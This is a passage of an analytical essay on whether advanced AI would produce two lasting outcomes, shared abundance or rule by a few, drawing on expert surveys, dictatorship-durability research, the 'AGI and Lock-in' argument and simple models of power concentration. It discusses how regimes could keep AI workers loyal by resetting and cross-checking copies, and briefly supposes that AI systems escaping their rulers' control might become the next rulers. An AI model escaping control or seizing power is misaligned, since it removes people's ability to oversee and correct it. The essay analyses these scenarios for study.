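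### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a different question with a much larger group, in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI. It was a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

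Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI, and then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

One of the risks was "power centralization", which the study defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups and so increasing inequality. On average, the experts gave an 18.0% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 without new safeguards. With safeguards, their average estimate fell to 11%. When everyone chose three top concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralization, more than chose any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

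The 18% and the 23% are close only by coincidence. Catastrophic harm could mean a global collapse of democracy, but it could also mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A few AI companies overcharging their customers by $25 billion a year for five years would qualify, even if nobody seized control. A takeover in 2040 would count towards the 23% but not the 18%.

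The difference in time period also matters. If the experts had meant an 18% chance of takeover every five years, and the risk stayed constant, the chance of a takeover between 2025 and 2100 would be 95%. Hardly anyone believes that, and neither does nonplus.

The 18% figure may also be too high even for the question the experts answered. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. Still, the fall from 18% to 11% is informative because the same group used the same scale both times. The experts thought sensible policy would reduce the risk but leave more than half of it. They expected such policy to do more about the risk from competition between AI developers, cutting it from 17% to 7%.

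### A second peak or a long tail?

Even if the 23% is right, whether the forecast has two peaks depends on how the other 77% is distributed. Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the 23%. Ana gives only 2% to control by a group of between 25 and a million people, and 75% to wider control. Her forecast has two peaks, with very little probability between them. Ben gives 45% to the middle range, which the two-outcome model treats as nearly empty, and 32% to wider control. If we measure group size in factors of ten, his forecast is highest for the smallest groups and falls as control gets wider, so it has only one peak.

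The choice of scale also matters. On a linear scale from one person to eight billion, groups of fewer than 25 take up almost no room, so any substantial probability for them makes a tall spike. On a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same space, those groups cover 14% of the range. Someone who had no idea what would happen and spread the probability evenly over that scale would give them 14%, so 23% is higher than that baseline, but not dramatically.

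The average severity for power centralization in the Delphi study was 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the experts had expected either catastrophe or negligible harm, an 18% chance of catastrophe would have given an average of only 1.72. An average of 3.47 means that the other 82% of the probability averages about 3.1, which is close to "substantial" harm. The study also reports that the experts gave a good deal of probability to the middle levels. Levels of harm are not the same as levels of control, but these experts clearly did not think that catastrophe and negligible harm were the only plausible outcomes.

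The coup routes offer the best argument for a gap. A coup usually either fails and leaves the old government in place, or succeeds and gives the plotters the whole state. Plotters with a loyal robot army would have little reason to settle for partial control. The economic and epistemic routes have no such threshold, and could leave power with 50 people, 5,000 or half a million. The forecast is therefore more likely to have a second peak if most of the risk comes from sudden seizures of power. It would help if forecasters gave separate probabilities for groups of those sizes, as well as for groups of fewer than 25.

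## Would either outcome last once it was reached?

A group that used AI to take over a country might lose it within a few years, as most dictators do. The two-outcome model requires tyranny to last much longer than that, and shared abundance to last too. No government so far has been permanent, so both claims depend on AI changing why governments fall.

### How long dictatorships last today

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) traces all 280 dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It distinguishes the ruler from the regime, which is the group that rulers come from and the rules by which it governs. In 1979, for example, Iran went from one dictatorial regime to another when clerics replaced the Shah. The average ruler lasted about seven years and the average regime about twice as long.

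Some kinds of regime last much longer than others. About 13% of military regimes collapsed each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies. At those rates, half of military regimes would collapse within five years and half of monarchies within 34. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for monarchies.

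Dictatorship tends to outlast individual dictators. More than half of the regimes that broke down were replaced by another dictatorship, and fewer than a quarter of all changes of leader brought democracy. People who lost their say to a small group might therefore be ruled by small groups for a very long time, even if no single group stayed in power for long.

Dictatorships have also become more durable. The typical one ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years after that, according to a calculation by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright reported in Democracy Digest. Digital surveillance and censorship spread in the same period, but *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) found that while digital repression reduced protest, its link to the survival of regimes was small and not statistically significant. Even so, 44 dictatorships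 fell between 2000 and 2017, 19 of them through elections and ten through protests, according to *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright).

### The argument for permanent rule

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that AI could end this turnover, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, that somebody has solved alignment, and that one institution already dominates the world's armies and economy. They argue that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they say much less about whether one would.

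The institution would have to stop its goals from changing. Under a written constitution, later generations have to guess what the founders would have thought about new problems. A regime with AGI could instead store an artificial mind that knew the founders' wishes in detail, and consult it about each new case. Computers already copy data almost perfectly, and keeping extra copies makes errors rarer. Suppose a stored binary digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping each year. If the regime keeps five copies in different places and resets them all to the majority version every year, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 1 in 100 million, or about 1 in 2,000 trillion with eleven copies.

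A dominant institution would also need workers who carried out its goals faithfully. *AGI and Lock-in* expects AI to do this more reliably than people, because supervisors could test copies of a system in thousands of simulated crises and inspect its internal workings. Such an institution would face an easier version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be good enough, and it could be slow and expensive because the institution would have no competitors to keep up with.

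An AI system might still change its views as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could frequently reset its AI workers to a state it had already tested, and have fresh copies check the experienced ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a simple version, in which a regime saves one perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its workforce with new copies of it. If an idea reliably made the systems disloyal, the regime could ban it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technical progress.

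Finally, the regime would have to stop anyone from building weapons to match its own, or from settling in space beyond its reach. It could do this by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year, less than a tenth of world output today. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that a regime would need nearly that much surveillance.

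They are least sure that an AI system's goals would stay fixed, since nobody can list every way the goals might drift. They are most confident that a regime would last if it stayed on Earth and accepted stagnation, because it would meet few situations its founders had not foreseen.

### What AI does to the old causes of collapse

Other countries can end a totalitarian regime by conquest or weaken it by example. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom *AGI and Lock-in* cites, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, but AI would not remove these threats by itself, because someone would first have to conquer or unite the world.

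Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests another way for rulers to escape foreign interference. If technology made defence far easier than attack, each government could hold its territory indefinitely, and several dictatorships could last side by side. Castles and trenches gave defenders a similar advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. Forethought thinks the advantage might become permanent once nothing important was left to invent, especially between groups that had settled different stars.

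The ruler's ageing and death look like the easiest cause to remove. Medicine might stop ageing, and an AI system doesn't age. Forethought imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) reports that among rulers who had already lasted at least twenty years, death in office was the most common way to leave power, at 31% of cases since the Cold War. Yet most dictators lose power long before old age. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg that, without ageing, the average dictator would rule only four years longer.

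A regime usually survives its ruler's death. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) describes a study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime was still in place through the following year. Coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a ruler died in office, compared with 32% of those in which one left by other means, the political science site Good Authority reports.

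Immortality could matter more for a ruler with unusual personal power. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that the death of such a dictator is especially likely to cause a crisis, and a dictator who had replaced his officials with AI would have more personal power than any ruler covered in the book. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman, 2014) finds that higher income tends to bring democracy within ten to twenty years, but mostly after the sitting dictator has gone. In the short run, fast growth helps the dictator stay in power. A ruler who did not age and had a booming AI economy could therefore keep growth from leading to democracy.

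Inventions have often changed who holds power and what people believe. Farming favoured hierarchies, for example, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A dominant regime could ban an invention that threatened it, and new inventions might eventually run out. But AI would speed up invention at first, so a new regime would have to get through its most turbulent years before it had the tools to secure itself.

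Forethought argues that rulers could reach "lock-in escape velocity", where being safe for ten years gives them time to make themselves safe for another twenty, and then for another forty. This can continue indefinitely only if the risk of failure shrinks as the stages get longer. If every stage carried a 10% chance of failure, a regime would almost certainly fall eventually, though it would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would last just over 10,000 years.

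AI would do most to prevent internal rebellion. Loyal machines would not join the rebels or stand aside, as soldiers and police sometimes do, and a large enough advantage in force would defeat any rebels who fought on without such help. Surveillance would also become cheaper. East Germany's secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens. Most dictatorships could never build an organisation of that size, but Frantz and colleagues point out that they no longer need one.

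### How such a regime could still fall

The argument's biggest gap is that it assumes the regime has no foreign rivals. A regime with rivals could not safely stop research to protect its AI from unsettling ideas, because a neighbour that continued would soon have better weapons. Rulers in the world of repressive blocs that Amodei describes would therefore be much less secure than those of a single world government. The blocs might still stabilise one another, for example through the treaties Forethought describes, in which two countries build the same binding terms into all their military AI and check each other's systems. This would require far better methods of inspecting AI than exist now.

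Rulers can also turn on each other. Svolik (2012) divides a dictator's troubles into controlling the masses and sharing power with the elite. The elite has been the greater danger. About two thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. Automation would shrink the elite, since a ruler would need fewer generals and ministers. But if twenty people took power together, any of them might want sole control, and some would know how to change the AI's instructions. They could have the AI enforce a bargain between them if they agreed on one before anyone gained an advantage. The danger seems greatest early on. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, coups removed only 10% of the rulers who had lasted twenty years. Even a successful plot would probably put another dictator in charge.

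Long-serving rulers make mistakes because they surround themselves with people who tell them what they want to hear. AI can help by gauging public opinion even where people are afraid to speak openly. But it might also make the problem worse, because a ruler could reset his AI advisers whenever they disagreed with him. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends resetting AI systems to keep their values from drifting, but the ruler would find it hard to tell disloyalty from good advice. He could probably survive many blunders if he had no rivals, though a single one might bring him down if he had armed neighbours.

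Faults in the AI are harder to assess. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because the technology crosses borders and develops unpredictably, and because police can't intimidate software. It adds that automation would leave these states with more unemployed and angry citizens. The paper's argument is persuasive if alignment remains unsolved, but the case for permanent rule assumes that somebody has solved it.

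Even fairly good alignment might not be enough for millions of years. Extra copies of a model protect against random faults, which affect one copy at a time. But if a thousand copies share a hidden flaw, they all make the same mistake, and a vote among them doesn't help. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar risk from hacking, which might do worldwide damage if one system runs everything, but much less if power is divided. These failures wouldn't necessarily free anyone else, because AI systems that escaped their rulers' control might become the next rulers.

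A worldwide regime with reliable AI could plausibly last far longer than any government in history. The case is much weaker for a regime that controls one country among several. A lasting regime also might not remain totalitarian. Forethought notes that rulers who could design their subjects to be loyal would have no reason to watch them.

### Why rich democracies have lasted

The best-known evidence on the durability of democracy comes from Przeworski and Limongi's *Modernization* (1997). They found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975 (in 1985 dollars; very roughly $18,000 today). Many poorer democracies had collapsed. They concluded that growth does not turn dictatorships into democracies, but that wealth protects existing democracies. On their evidence, shared abundance should be extremely secure, since it would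 put every country far above the threshold.

The lack of collapses among rich democracies is weaker evidence of their durability than it seems, because there have been few of them and most are young. If thirty democracies each had a 1 in 300 chance of collapsing every year, there would still be a 5% chance that none collapsed in thirty years. At that rate, about 28% of them would collapse within a century.

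Some later scholars think wealth and democracy both have much older historical causes. Treisman's findings suggest that growth does help create democracies, but with a delay. Acemoglu and colleagues also found an effect in the other direction, with a transition to democracy raising a country's income per head by about 20%. The link between wealth and democracy is better supported than the explanation for it. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes, 1999), a review of the research, found strong evidence that democracy is more likely in developed countries and that regimes of all kinds are more likely to change during economic downturns.

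Recent democratic decline has weakened the idea that democracies are safe above a certain income. The V-Dem Institute, which rates the world's political systems, reported in 2020 that Hungary was no longer a democracy, although its income was well above Przeworski and Limongi's figure. An elected government had weakened the courts, the press and the opposition over several years, without a coup. Boese and colleagues (2021) found that economic development makes such a decline less likely to start but gives no protection once it has started. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to decline avoided a breakdown.

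### Does wealth protect a democracy that does not need workers?

Every rich democracy so far has needed its people, so high income may have protected democracy only because it came with educated workers, broad taxation and large armies. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research on why democracies arose and why they lasted, and asks which of those reasons would still hold after large-scale automation.

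He finds three main reasons why elites agreed to share power. The first two, which also appear in the leverage argument, are that elites needed soldiers and educated workers. Many countries gave more people the vote around the time of major wars, perhaps in return for military service. The third is that growth made societies more equal, so the rich had less to fear from redistribution. Automation could reverse this too, by increasing inequality until the rich had a great deal to lose from elections.

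Democracy can survive the loss of a reason for creating it. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and young men kept the vote. Von Knebel therefore treats survival as a separate question. He suggests that democracies have lasted partly because they outperformed dictatorships at innovation, war and handling information. The evidence on innovation is mixed, and democracies may win more wars because they choose them more carefully. He thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear, because AI could do the central planning that Soviet officials could not.

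His account of wealth draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argues that the rich tolerate democracy more readily when they can move their capital abroad, because this limits how heavily voters can tax it. Oil fields can't move, which may help explain why oil states stay authoritarian. If AI wealth were equally fixed in place, its owners would have more reason to oppose democracy. But as Trammell and Patel's tax problem illustrates, owners could direct new investment to whichever country taxed it least. They might then tolerate elections because voters couldn't tax them heavily. In that case democracy would survive, but abundance might no longer be shared.

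Wealth might still protect democracy even in an economy that no longer needed workers. In later work, Przeworski argued that people in rich countries have little to gain by overthrowing the system, since extra income matters less once people have plenty. Enormous abundance would strengthen this effect, but it would do little to restrain somebody who wanted power for its own sake or feared that a rival would seize it first. AI would also make seizing power easier, because a plotter would need fewer allies. The old income threshold is therefore a poor guide to an automated economy. Von Knebel himself warns that the history of modern democracy is too short for firm generalisations.

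He suggests that the most stable governments after automation might resemble the Gulf monarchies, which give their citizens a comfortable living but little political power. Such governments would have some of the popular support that has helped democracies last. If so, the most lasting outcome would combine abundance with rule by a few.

### Is it easier to go one way than the other?

If the past is a guide, shared abundance should be more likely to last than totalitarian rule. Rich democracies have rarely fallen, while even the most durable kind of dictatorship has failed at a rate of about 2% a year. Advanced AI could reverse this, because it would weaken the main threats to dictators and some of the main supports of democracy.

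A rich democracy might also already have many of the tools a dictatorship needs. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of government and finds that features that enable authoritarian rule, including large centralised databases, links between civilian and military systems, and weak oversight, also appear in democracies. These features do not require especially advanced AI. A would-be dictator could take over a working surveillance system, while somebody trying to restore democracy after a long dictatorship would have to rebuild courts, parties and a free press, perhaps among people who had never known them.

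The long-run result could depend heavily on whether one outcome is more likely to end than the other. Suppose shared abundance has a 0.5% chance each year of turning into tyranny, and tyranny has a 0.1% chance each year of turning back. At these invented rates, both outcomes would last for centuries on average. But a world that started in shared abundance would have a 38% chance of being a tyranny after a hundred years, and in the very long run it would spend 83% of its time as one. If tyranny never ended, the world would eventually become a permanent tyranny, however small the yearly chance of abundance turning into one.

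Forethought accepts that a dictator might choose to give power back but does not find this reassuring, because people who seize power are more likely than most to be cruel or narcissistic, and nobody would be in a position to argue with them.

The better hope is to make shared abundance just as hard to overturn. The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* work for many goals, so a democracy could build AI systems that enforced its constitution and blocked every route to change except voting. Forethought thinks the liberal values of the American founders could last for an extremely long time this way. The system would need to limit what voters could change, or a majority could elect a government that abolished elections. It would also need to be strong enough to defeat a coup, so anyone who took it over would have the means to carry one out.

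A democracy could reduce this danger by dividing enforcement among several independent systems, at the risk that they would disagree in a crisis. It would also have to leave citizens some way to correct a bad constitution, and a would-be dictator could use any such provision. A dictator who wants to make his rule permanent has a simpler task, because he can remove all such provisions without anyone's consent.

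## Do self-reinforcing processes lead to exactly two outcomes?

Even if shared abundance and rule by a few might each last for centuries once established, the world could end up in neither. For the two-outcome model to hold, something must move societies out of the states in between. People who accept the model usually point to self-reinforcement, in which those who have power use it to get more. Self-reinforcement does happen, but it doesn't produce two outcomes on its own.

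### A small model of power

The model below is an illustration and doesn't describe any real society. Let x be the share of power that a narrow group holds, from 0 to 1. It changes at the speed

dx/dt = k·x(1 − x)(x − ½) + m(½ − x)

The k term represents self-reinforcement. If the group has more than half of the power, this term is positive and the group gains more. If it has less than half, everyone else gains at its expense. The effect fades near 0 and 1, where one side has almost nothing left to lose. The m term represents forces that even out power, such as rivals copying the leader's technology or employees leaving to start competing firms. These forces pull x towards ½ from either side.

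Both parts contain x − ½, so we can take it out as a common factor:

dx/dt = (x − ½)[k·x(1 − x) − m]

The share stops changing when either factor is zero. That always happens at x = ½. It also happens wherever x(1 − x) equals m/k. But x(1 − x) is never larger than ¼, so if m/k is above ¼ there is no other resting point. If m/k is below ¼, solving x² − x + m/k = 0 gives two more:

x = ½ ± ½√(1 − 4m/k)

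When m/k is 0.1, the square root is about 0.77 and the two values are about 0.11 and 0.89.

To see whether x would stay at these values, we can check how it changes nearby. If x is 0.6, then x(1 − x) is 0.24, which is more than 0.1, so x rises. If x is 0.95, then x(1 − x) is only about 0.05, so x falls. So x ends up at 0.89 from any starting point above ½ and, by symmetry, at 0.11 from any starting point below ½. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction, and here ½ is the threshold between two basins. A society exactly at ½ would stay there until the slightest disturbance moved it into one of the basins. If m/k is 0.3 instead, x falls from 0.6 and rises from 0.4, so ½ becomes the only attractor.

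The ratio also determines how extreme the attractors are:

| m/k | Where x settles |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.24 | 0.40 or 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.28 or 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 or 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 or 0.99 |

In the top row, powerful people still use their power to get more, but the forces that mix power outweigh this. The earlier example of two firms competing for compute worked the same way when the leader's advantage shrank each round. The second row has two attractors, but neither resembles tyranny. They might be two ordinary democracies, one with rather more powerful companies. Anyone arguing for two extreme outcomes therefore has to show that self-reinforcement is many times as strong as the forces that mix power.

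Even then, a society could stay in the middle for a long time. Suppose k is 0.1 per year and m is 0.01 per year. A society that starts at 0.51 is in the basin of narrow control, but it takes about 257 years to reach 0.8, and one that starts at 0.6 takes about a century. If AI made both processes ten times as fast, these times would fall to about 26 and 10 years. So the model's second condition, a thin middle, depends on speed as well as on the number of attractors.

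Even with two attractors, the forecast can have a single peak, as it did for the marble deep in one hollow. Suppose m/k is 0.1, our best estimate of x today is 0.35, and the error in that estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance that x is really above ½, and so leads to narrow control, is about 1 in 740, so the forecast has a single peak at 0.11. With an estimate of 0.45, the chance of narrow control rises to 16%. We would give the two outcomes similar odds only if we thought society was very close to the threshold.

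### What AI and policy could change

In this model, AI could create the two attractors. Suppose a society is stable at ½ because m/k is 0.3. If workers lose their leverage, a force that spreads power weakens and m falls. If an AI lead helps a company extend its lead, k rises. Once m/k drops below ¼, ½ becomes a threshold, and small events determine which attractor the society moves toward.

Policy can also change the ratio m/k. Suppose x has settled at 0.89 and a government breaks up a few companies, which brings x down to 0.6. With m/k still at 0.1, x climbs back to 0.89. A permanent rule that made it easier for competitors to enter the market could raise m/k to 0.3, and x would then drift down to ½ without any break-up. The rule would have to stay in force, because if a later government repealed it when x had reached 0.55, power would start to concentrate again.

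So far the model treats both sides equally, but many arguments about AI claim that it favours concentration, whoever is ahead. We can represent this by adding a constant push towards narrow control. When m/k is 0.1 and x is between 0.11 and ½, the original model pulls x downwards, most strongly at about x = 0.28, where the pull equals 0.022k. If the push is any stronger than that, x no longer has a stable low value, and every society ends up at about 0.95. If the push later stopped, x would settle at 0.89 rather than return to 0.11.

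If AI concentrates power strongly enough by default, only one outcome is possible. Anyone who believes in both a strong default and two possible outcomes would need to explain what could keep a society in lasting shared abundance while the pressure toward concentration continues. Laws passed in time might do so, but then the model must include them.

Nobody has measured k or m for a real society, and a single number can't describe everything about power. Choosing a different measure can also change the number of outcomes.

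### A model with three outcomes

The model above describes only how power is divided, so it leaves out countries where no government is strong enough to collect taxes or enforce laws. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models a contest between an elite that controls the state and the rest of society. The elite builds up state capacity, such as tax offices, courts and police, while society builds up its ability to organise, protest and resist.

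They find three stable outcomes. In a despotic state, the elite dominates. In a weak state, society is so strong compared with the elite that hardly any government develops. In an inclusive state, which lies between these two, each side is strong enough to check the other. They called this middle region the narrow corridor in an earlier book.

Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that both sides invest more when they are evenly matched, because a little extra capacity could decide the contest. When one side is far ahead, a little more makes hardly any difference. The second is that capacity is harder to build from a low level. Britain, for example, could not collect an excise tax effectively until it had trained, paid and supervised officials posted around the country. After that, collecting more was much easier.

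An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Measure each side's capacity from 0 to 1. Suppose the benefit of a little more capacity is 1 minus the gap between the sides, and the effort needed to maintain capacity is 0.6, or more for a side below 0.3. Each side above 0.3 then grows if the gap is less than 0.4 and shrinks if it is more. If society starts at 0.5 and the state at 0.8, both grow until they reach 1. If society starts at 0.3, with the state still at 0.8, the gap is too wide, so society's capacity falls to zero and the state's settles at 0.4. The despotic state ends up less capable than the inclusive one because its rulers have no opponent to keep up with. Acemoglu and Robinson draw the same conclusion from their general model.

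Now suppose AI adds 0.2 to the capacity of every state. A country with society at 0.7 and the state at 0.2 was on its way to having no working government. The boost narrows its gap from 0.5 to 0.3, and it becomes inclusive. A country with society at 0.5 and the state at 0.8 was on its way to becoming inclusive, but the boost widens its gap from 0.3 to 0.5, and it becomes despotic. Because the effect depends on where a country starts, the question of whether AI helps governments or citizens overall may not have a useful answer.

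The historical evidence for three outcomes is suggestive at best. Acemoglu and Robinson compare Switzerland with Prussia, which became despotic, and with Montenegro, which had almost no state until the twentieth century. Switzerland and the core of the later Prussian state both belonged to the Holy Roman Empire in 1600, and Switzerland and Montenegro both had mountains and clans. The comparison supports the idea that modest early differences can grow. But because Acemoglu and Robinson chose three countries that had turned out differently, it can't show whether there are three possible outcomes, five, or a continuous range.

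### AGI in the narrow corridor

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the corridor to AGI and see a danger on each side. Better surveillance could make governments too powerful, creating what they call a despotic Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. AGI could also spread to companies, criminals and private groups that coordinate thousands of AI agents. If these groups outperformed the government or ignored it, the result could be an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to provide order or protect anyone's rights.

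An absent Leviathan is neither shared abundance nor totalitarian rule. It also complicates a common remedy for concentrated power, giving as many people as possible access to advanced AI. Spreading power can only help in the two-outcome model, but it can go too far in the corridor model. For example, a country with society at 0.8 and the state at 0.5 is heading for an inclusive state. If AI adds 0.2 to society's capacity, the gap widens from 0.3 to 0.5 and the state collapses.

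Bullock and colleagues describe free societies as "meta-stable", meaning they depend on a balance that technology can upset. This makes the corridor sound more precarious than it is in the formal model, where a country well inside it recovers from small shocks and the state and society both grow stronger.

The bigger danger is that AI could close the corridor. In the numerical example, the benefit of extra capacity is never more than 1. If strikes stopped working and surveillance made protest dangerous, the cost of keeping up society's capacity might rise from 0.6 to above 1. Society would then lose capacity however evenly matched the two sides were. The inclusive state and the weak state would both disappear, leaving despotism as the only outcome, even for a country with excellent institutions.

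Governments may not get their boost soon, however. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which software identified fake firms set up for tax fraud. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department had no clear procedure for dealing with them and often acted late or inconsistently. If private groups adopt AI faster than officials do, a weak state could be the more immediate risk, even if despotism is the greater risk later.

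### What happened to the twin peaks

Economists have used data to study whether countries were heading for two outcomes. Quah (1996), in *Twin Peaks*, reported that national incomes per head were separating into a rich group and a poor group, and that the middle would eventually vanish. A country in the poorest 5% could reach the top, as South Korea and Singapore showed, but on average it would take hundreds of years.

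Quah estimated how often countries moved between income levels and then projected those rates forward. As an invented example, if every 15 years 5% of poor countries move up to the middle, 5% of rich countries drop down to it, and 20% of middle-income countries become rich and another 20% poor, then in the long run 44% of countries are poor, 44% are rich and 11% are in between. But if 20% of poor countries move up instead of 5%, only 17% are poor in the long run and 67% are rich. Changing one rate removes the peak at the poor end, so the projection depends on the assumption that the rates stay the same.

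Fiaschi and Johnson (2025), in *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita*, tested whether the pattern of countries' movements between income levels stayed the same, using data on 102 countries from 1970 to 2019. Movements between 1970 and 1995 implied two peaks in the long-run distribution, as Quah had found. The pattern changed in the late 1990s, and movements between 2000 and 2010 implied only one peak. Signs of two peaks reappear after 2010, but only in movements measured over five years, not ten, and they are not statistically significant.

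The distribution changed much less than the projections. It still had two peaks in 2000 and 2010. The gap between the top and the rest narrowed in the 2000s, mostly because the richest countries fell back towards the average. Imam (2026) also finds in *Convergence from Above* that some apparent catching up comes from this kind of decline. Countries richer than their long-run prospects suggest tend to grow more slowly afterwards. Johnson and Papageorgiou (2018) looked back over fifty years in *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?* and concluded that developing countries as a group had not closed the gap with rich ones.

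Other measures show more progress. The Gini coefficient for differences between countries, where 0 means all countries have the same average income, fell from about 0.60 in 1990 to 0.52 in 2015 and has been flat since, according to the Global Development Institute. If we count people instead of countries, the two peaks have merged into one, largely because many people in China and India have joined the middle class.

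The number of peaks even depends on the scale used to plot the same data. Vollmer, Holzmann and Schwaiger (2012), in *Peaks vs. Components*, found two peaks for 1970 to 1990 when they plotted countries' incomes in dollars, but three on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of income takes up the same space. For later years, they found evidence of three peaks in dollars but only one on the logarithmic scale.

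They therefore prefer to fit several overlapping bell curves to the logarithm of income and count the curves, since the result doesn't depend on the scale. This gives three groups of countries until 1995 and two afterwards. Between 1970 and 1990 the middle group grew from about a third of all countries to half while the poor group shrank, whereas Quah saw the middle emptying in much the same period. Economists also disagree about whether the peaks were ever attractors or just a temporary effect of some countries growing unusually fast.

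Quah described a real pattern in his data, but his forecast of a vanishing middle depended on processes that were changing just as he published it. Forecasts about AI have this weakness to a greater degree, because their premise is that AI will change how societies work.

### Do political regimes gather at two ends?

Data on political systems bear more directly on who holds power. The V-Dem Institute asks thousands of experts to rate countries on matters such as censorship and the fairness of elections, and sorts them into four types. Closed autocracies hold no real multi-party elections for their leaders. Electoral autocracies hold such elections but don't allow fair competition. Electoral democracies have free and fair elections. Liberal democracies also protect individual and minority rights and have courts and legislatures that constrain the government (Our World in Data, 2026).

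Democracy Without Borders reports the number of countries of each type in 2025, and Re: Russia gives the number of people who live in them:

| Type | Countries | People (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 2.3 |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 3.8 |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 1.6 |
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 0.6 |

The two middle types include 63% of countries and about 65% of people, so by this count political systems clearly don't cluster at the two ends. But the types are broad, and a small change in score can move a country near a boundary into another type, so more detailed ratings give a better picture. *The principal components of electoral regimes* (Wiesner, Bien and Wilson, 2024) plots 12,296 yearly observations of countries between 1900 and 2021. The densest cluster is at the democratic end, while less democratic countries are much more spread out.

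They also found a possible reason countries struggle to stay halfway between dictatorship and democracy. Among the least democratic countries, those that allow more free speech and association tend to have worse-run elections, with more violence and vote-buying. Beyond a certain level of democracy, civil liberties and the quality of elections improve together. A dictatorship that opens up a little may therefore see disorder before the benefits of democracy, and its rulers may decide to reverse the reforms.

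Evidence on stability fits this. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) measured how much similar political systems changed over the following years. Full democracies such as Norway changed least, and only gradually. Tightly controlled autocracies such as communist Albania stayed the same for a long time and then changed abruptly. Systems in between were less stable overall, and one group, which included Rwanda in the years before its civil war, was especially unstable.

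Yet mixed systems have sometimes been stable. Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, measured how long countries stayed close to their starting point on a two-dimensional map of political systems. Between 1900 and 1930 the map had two stable regions, a democratic one and a middle one made up of colonies and monarchies, such as South Africa, Hungary and Japan. The democratic region remained stable throughout, but the stable middle region disappeared around the middle of the century as empires and monarchies fell. An autocratic region took its place, was strongest between 1960 and 1990, and has weakened since.

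An observer in 1925 looking for stable forms of government would therefore have identified democracy and monarchy but missed the type of dictatorship that proved durable a few decades later. A list of the stable outcomes of advanced AI, drawn up in advance, could miss an important outcome in the same way.

It is also uncertain whether these stable regions are attractors, because a country may stay where it is without anything pulling it back. Uhlig and colleagues simulated countries that wait a random time and then jump a random distance, with both drawn from the data. The simulation has no built-in pull towards democracy or autocracy, but it closely matched how far 108 real countries moved between 1990 and 2020. However, the researchers excluded from their averages any period in which a country had not yet moved away, so the most stable regions are probably more stable than their map suggests.

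*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) projects the movements of countries forward, much as Quah did with incomes. In the long run, the largest group of countries is highly democratic and a sizeable minority has very low democracy scores. This is the closest the data come to a two-peaked political future, but the projection depends on past rates of change continuing. In *Democracy Report 2026*, however, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic and only 18 that are becoming more democratic. The United States has dropped from liberal to electoral democracy. According to the V-Dem researcher Staffan Lindberg, cited by Re: Russia, today's declines are slower than those of the twentieth century and usually stop short of the complete dictatorship seen then. Many countries may therefore stay in the middle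 for some time.

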